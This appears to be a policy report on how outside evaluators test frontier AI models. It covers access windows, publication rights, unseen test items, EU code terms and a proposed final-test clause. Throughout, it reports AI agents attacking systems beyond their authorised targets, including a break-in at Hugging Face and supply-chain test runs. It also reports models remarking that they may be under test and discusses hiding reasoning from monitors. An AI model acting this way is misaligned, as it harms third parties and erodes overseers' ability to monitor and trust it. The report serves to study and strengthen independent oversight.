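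The last two rows of the table matter because OpenAI checks for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that Astra writes before it acts. A model that can control its written reasoning, or solve harder problems without writing any, could hide more from this check. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitoring. It cautioned that the maths result might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

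### A different result from OpenAI's own test

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" and presented it as a clear improvement on the same general question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test based on an earlier incident in which the company's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

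Both results may be correct. In OpenAI's test, a model working on an extremely hard problem could cheat by attacking one of two services planted near its target. In the British test, the model was tempted by what looked like open internet access. Astra may have learned to resist the first temptation but not the second. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match its own test, so the zero result is not necessarily due to tuning. It also acknowledges that the result does not prove Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

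OpenAI chose a test that followed from its own incident, while the institute built a new one around recent attacks on real open-source projects and found that the newer model did worse on it. This is a strong argument for letting an outside evaluator design some of the tests. One set of unseen items may also not be enough for a final test, because a model can do very well on one unseen test and badly on another.

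OpenAI's capability tests also show the value of new test items. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

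### The testing window and the version tested

According to the system card, the institute had "a limited amount of testing time" for its work on monitoring, but OpenAI does not say how many days. The institute did not have time to test how easily people could monitor Astra while it worked as an agent, which is how Astra would carry out a cyber-attack.

OpenAI gives more detail about another outside tester, Apollo Research, which looked for deception and sabotage. Apollo had three days for testing and could see Astra's written reasoning on two of them. Between 41% and 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning was allowed, included a remark that Astra might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, because of these remarks and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

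OpenAI's interface often failed to give the institute summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber exercises. The institute had planned to use these summaries to monitor models during cyber evaluations. Missing summaries could therefore make the tests themselves less safe, which is a concern after an incident in which agents attacked real people.

OpenAI describes the version that Apollo tested as "near-final", but does not say which version the UK institute tested. The Next Web calls the UK institute's version pre-release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much OpenAI changed the model between that test and the launch.

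### What happened after the findings

OpenAI does not appear to have described any change to Astra in response to the British findings, or any retest of the released version by the institute. It revised the alignment section of its system card on 9 September, but the revisions mainly clarified OpenAI's own tests and their limits.

OpenAI launched Astra with a new monitoring system, which reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. The system might stop some of the behaviour the institute found, but it runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some requests, it also cannot pause the conversation automatically. The institute has not published a rate for Astra with all the released product's protections in place, and that rate could be much lower than 12%.

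The US institute does not appear to have published findings on either model, and OpenAI's card does not appear to report a US government test of Astra. The blog post that lists the US government among Astra's first testers also says the government helped write the access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities. If that is right, American officials probably know a good deal about both models, but none of it has reached the public.

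| Point | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who received findings | The UK institute had none to share; any US findings are unpublished | OpenAI and the public; it is unknown whether the US institute did |
| Who may publish | Unknown | OpenAI and the UK institute both did; it is unknown whether OpenAI could have objected |
| Testing window | None for the UK institute before release; unknown for US testers | "Limited"; number of days not given |
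| Version tested | Unknown | Pre-release; exact version not named |
| Unseen items | Unknown | A new British test, but no published result for the release version |
| After a bad result | Unknown | Release went ahead; no specific fix or retest reported |

### Publishing after release

Customers learned more about Astra on release day than they had about Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 in 2024, when the institutes' results came out weeks later. OpenAI's system card reported the 60 attacks in 499 runs. It also reported that explicitly ruling out internet access reduced the attacks about thirtyfold, a finding customers could use immediately.

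The institute published its own post 25 days after the release began. The most important addition was a comparison with earlier models. OpenAI had published GPT-5.6 Sol's results beside Astra's for its own scope test, where Astra did better, but not for the British supply-chain test, where Astra did worse. There may have been an innocent reason for the omission, such as unfinished work on the older model, but someone who read only the launch page would have thought Astra was less likely to exceed its instructions. An institute that can publish its own findings can correct such an impression.

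Late publication can still lead to repairs, because OpenAI can change Astra or its monitoring at any time. Other developers can also learn about a kind of failure they may not have tested for. But late publication comes too late to inform the decision to launch, or the decisions of customers who adopted the model in those 25 days without knowing how it compared with its predecessor.

Publishing the test also makes it somewhat less useful, since developers can now train their next models on similar scenarios. The institute would need new scenarios to find out whether those models had learned to respect limits in general.

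Mythos 5.1 was difficult for the UK institute to test even after release, because Anthropic offered it only to approved American organisations. The institute could not get it as an ordinary customer, as it can with a model on general sale such as Claude Opus 5.5. Even with a model on general sale, the institute would need special access to test it without the safeguards in place.

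## Arrangements that fix time, publication rights or unseen items

The European Union has published several of the terms that the American and British agreements leave open or keep secret. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can choose whether to sign, sets out one way to meet those duties. The lead drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that the extra duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

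### Time and version in the EU code

Before a signatory puts such a model on the EU market, it must have independent outside evaluators test it. The signatory can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that an early draft named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as a possible tester. In the final version, the developer picks the evaluator. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions earlier discussions about dropping the external testing requirement.

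Under the code, evaluators must have enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The code gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". That would be a large improvement on the three days that Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, but it is an example, not a minimum, so a developer could argue that a familiar automated test needs less. The code also entitles evaluators to computing budgets that allow for re-runs, engineering support, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but it sets aside no time for a feedback round.

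The rule on changed models is stricter. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that could undermine its case for the model's safety, a new risk assessment and report "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market". Such changes include further training, access to more tools, and more computing power when the model runs. The published American and British documents contain nothing comparable.

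But the developer judges whether a change is large enough to count, and it need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". If it trained a model for another week after the outside test and concluded that the results still held, it could probably release the new version without having the evaluators test it again.

The code also protects test items. Developers may not undermine outside tests by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators expressly permit it. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a developer's report to the AI Office include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If that requirement covers outside tests, as the wording suggests, the developer needs copies of some items that it is not supposed to store. Evaluators could retire those items afterwards.

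Signatories to the code promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, so a bad result can prevent a release, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company need not send its report to the AI Office until the day of release. The office can allow a company acting in good faith another 15 business days if the company sends an interim report first.

### The Commission's own power to test

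The Commission can also test a model itself, a power that took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. It can do so to check a company's compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Because this is a power to investigate, most models will probably reach the market without such a test.

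*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles details that the American and British institutes have to negotiate. The European Commission sets the deadline for access and can demand the model's weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the company to "disable any logging measures that could track or record the Commission's access", which would protect unseen items better than any published American or British term. Unlike either institute, the Commission can also order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", in urgent cases where there is initial evidence of an infringement.

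The Commission may appoint outside experts to run a test. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward for experienced evaluators, who have often signed non-disclosure agreements with the companies whose models they test.

The Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, binds these experts and covers what companies send to the AI Office under the code. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission may not disclose documents "in so far as they contain business secrets or other confidential information". These provisions are mainly meant to protect companies' secrets, and they give the public no clear right to see a test result.

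A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, but only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It then receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and has at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, provided they do not share it with the company. A similar arrangement would suit a final untouched test, because an independent expert could check the scoring on the company's behalf without revealing the items to its engineers. The arrangement would also have met part of the US senators' complaint about the restrictions on Anthropic, that a company may be unable to challenge evidence it has not seen.

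### What private evaluators may publish

METR, the research non-profit that tested an early checkpoint of o1, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post" (METR, 2026). Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice. METR explains that OpenAI had shared sensitive information, which is a good reason for legal review. But a right of approval could also let a company hold up an embarrassing conclusion that reveals no secret. There is no sign that OpenAI has done so.

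In exchange, METR got unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up the software the model works in. METR's report is dated 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations. An outside evaluator can therefore test the final checkpoint and publish by release day.

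This still fell short of a final untouched test. METR used existing software tasks, and OpenAI's servers had probably received many of them before, because METR had measured earlier OpenAI models in a similar way. The release also did not depend on a pass mark. Another private evaluator of the same model, SecureBio, tested a "representative launch candidate" with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That candidate may not have been exactly the version that customers received.

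METR tries to make up for the developer's right of approval by describing what it left out. After its report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI received the interim report on 1 August 2025 and had six days to act on it before GPT-5 came out.

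METR got better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR might disclose, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. This protects trade secrets without letting a company veto the conclusions, though a company could still weaken a conclusion by refusing to release the evidence for it.

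METR has used a different method with Anthropic. It reviewed the full text of the company's report on sabotage risks, including passages Anthropic planned to remove before publication, and could therefore judge whether the cuts were reasonable. But it was responding to Anthropic's case, which is a more limited job than making an independent one.

Developers can also influence assessors through money. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though companies give it free access and usage credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is less clear what terms Apollo Research works under, or whether OpenAI had to approve the findings on Astra in the model's system card.

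The EU code gives evaluators stronger rights, especially after release. A company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities must state that it "cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days" from the day it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and not to train their models on material from the tests without permission.

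Before release, the code lets outside evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings", but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer with a non-disclosure agreement like OpenAI's could argue that its right of approval still applies.

### Who holds the DualChem questions

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the US institute, is a public attempt to create unseen test items. The government chose the subject, experts compiled the 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Models generally get about half the questions right, and the best get about 67%, FedScoop reports. They also answered most questions even when they recognised that the information could be used for harm. A developer could therefore greatly improve its results by training on the questions, either to raise its model's accuracy or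 to teach it when to refuse.

Scale says the data is held out, but it is unclear whether Scale, the institute or both hold it. Scale also works for AI developers and has advertised for freelance chemists to help train generative models (Scale AI, *Chemistry Expertise Sought for AI Training*). There is no evidence that any DualChem question has reached a developer this way. But a chemist who writes test questions and later writes training material could reuse an idea without copying the wording, which would be hard to detect. The institute could reduce this risk by barring question writers from training work for a period, or by writing part of the test itself and not showing it to Scale.

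Running the test also exposes the questions to any developer that hosts its own model. There are several ways to limit the exposure:

- A contract can forbid the developer to store the questions or train on them, as the EU code does. The evaluator has no easy way to check that the developer complies.
- The evaluator can have logging switched off, as the Commission may require. But logs also help a company notice when an agent starts attacking outside systems during a test, as agents did several times in 2026. The evaluator would then have to watch the agent itself.
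- The evaluator can run the model on its own secure computers. The questions stay private, but the developer has to let the weights out of its control, which creates a risk of theft.
- The evaluator can use each question only once with each developer. This requires no special technology but a large supply of questions.

Under the last of these rules, DualChem would have enough questions to test only three models from one developer if each final test used 200 new ones. An accuracy of 50% on 200 questions also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test would not detect small improvements.

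### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An evaluator who works inside a company could follow a model through each change and would know which version the company released. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. It is unclear what these evaluators may publish, whether they may report to a government institute, and whether they may withhold test items from the company.

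An investigation in August gives some idea of how this might work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove material from their report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states at the start that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". An agreement could usefully require this assurance from every embedded evaluator, but it depends on the evaluators having seen enough to know what was important, which is harder in six days than in a permanent post.

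In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, one of which is an independent external auditor or evaluator. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls are working, and that an independent board committee receives the reports. Neither Mascellino nor Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions any duty to publish the reports or give them to the US institute. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

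An audit of controls need not involve testing a model. The auditor could still check the company's records to confirm that it released the same version that the evaluators tested, which the institutes often cannot do.

Under the accord, the company apparently chooses its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from a pool of voluntary industry fees, and decide who audits whom. An auditor could then publish a harsh report without losing its next contract. The paper's statement that safety claims rely entirely on developers and the firms they select is overstated, since the UK institute found flaws in several of these models. But neither government institute can test everything, and a developer can pressure an evaluator it pays.

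### What a final-test clause would contain

A clause requiring a final untouched test could borrow much of its wording from these arrangements. It would need at least six terms:

1. **Version.** The developer names the version it will release, including the weights, filters, standing instructions and tools. It changes none of them between the start of the test and the release.
2. **Items.** The evaluator uses only items that it has never reported to the developer or run on the developer's systems. The developer does not record them.
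3. **One run.** The evaluator fixes the scoring, the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance, then runs the test once. It repeats a run only for technical faults that the parties have defined beforehand.
4. **Results.** The developer receives the result and every dangerous answer as soon as scoring ends. The evaluator publishes its conclusion by release day. The developer may ask it to remove trade secrets but has no right to approve the conclusion.
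5. **Consequence.** If the model fails, the developer does not release it until a changed version has passed a test with new items.
6. **New test.** The developer notifies the evaluator of later changes. Further training, weaker filters, new tools or a serious incident lead to another final test.

The first term is the hardest to verify. The developer can give the evaluator a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. But a customer or an institute that reaches the model over the internet cannot tell which file is running. Somebody has to inspect the servers to check, and so far the Commission has the clearest right to do so.

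Agreements need to define technical faults because a fault can prevent an institute from finishing its checks before launch. A configuration problem kept the UK institute from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and OpenAI launched the model without that verification. This clause would have required OpenAI to supply a working version first.

The pass mark determines how many items the evaluator needs. Suppose the parties agree that a model should give dangerous help in response to fewer than 1% of harmful requests, and they want a model at that limit to have only a 5% chance of passing. If the evaluator allows no failures, it needs about 300 requests. But a model ten times safer than the limit would then still fail about a quarter of the time, because one unlucky answer is enough. A longer test that allows a failure or two avoids most of these needless delays:

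| Harmful requests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 475 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 630 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

The pass mark also has to be stricter if the developer can retry. To keep an unsafe model's overall chance of passing at 5% across three attempts, each against new requests, the evaluator must set the mark so that the model has about a 1.7% chance of passing each one.

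The last term needs some flexibility, because companies may adjust their filters every few days and no institute could run 600 new requests each time. The parties could agree on a list of minor changes that require only a short check. Companies could release urgent repairs immediately and have them tested afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log cases of misbehaviour by their agents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Such an investigation could also determine whether the model needs another final test.

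### The costs of such a clause

A final test would delay releases. The test might take only a few days, but the developer could not improve the model during that time, and if the model failed, the developer would need more time to fix and retest it. Even a two-week delay could hurt a company racing a competitor to market. If only one developer accepted the clause, its rivals would not face the same delay.

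The evaluator would also find some flaws later than it could have. It would not be hiding anything, because it would not know what the reserved items reveal until it ran them, but it could have run them and reported the results weeks earlier. The delay matters even for an unreleased model, because a model can do damage before any customer has it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from agents that the company was using internally. The case for holding items back is weaker still once a product is on sale, as ChatGPT agent was when CAISI found its two security flaws.

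There are also published objections to frequent retesting. Under the EU code's principle of proportionality, developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate", and repeating a full biology test because a coding tool changed would be wasteful. This supports limiting what triggers a retest more than it supports skipping the test before release. The UK institute's view that the science is too new for certification is a more serious difficulty, since a pass mark requires the parties to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

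The current proposals are mostly about who should test and who should pay. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes independent third-party evaluation, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures could produce more qualified evaluators, but a developer could still change its model after the evaluators finish.

Developers could adopt a final test together, so that none of them fell behind the others by testing. The accord already commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and a shared rule that delays every product could attract similar lawsuits. A legal requirement would reduce that risk and also bind companies that had not volunteered.
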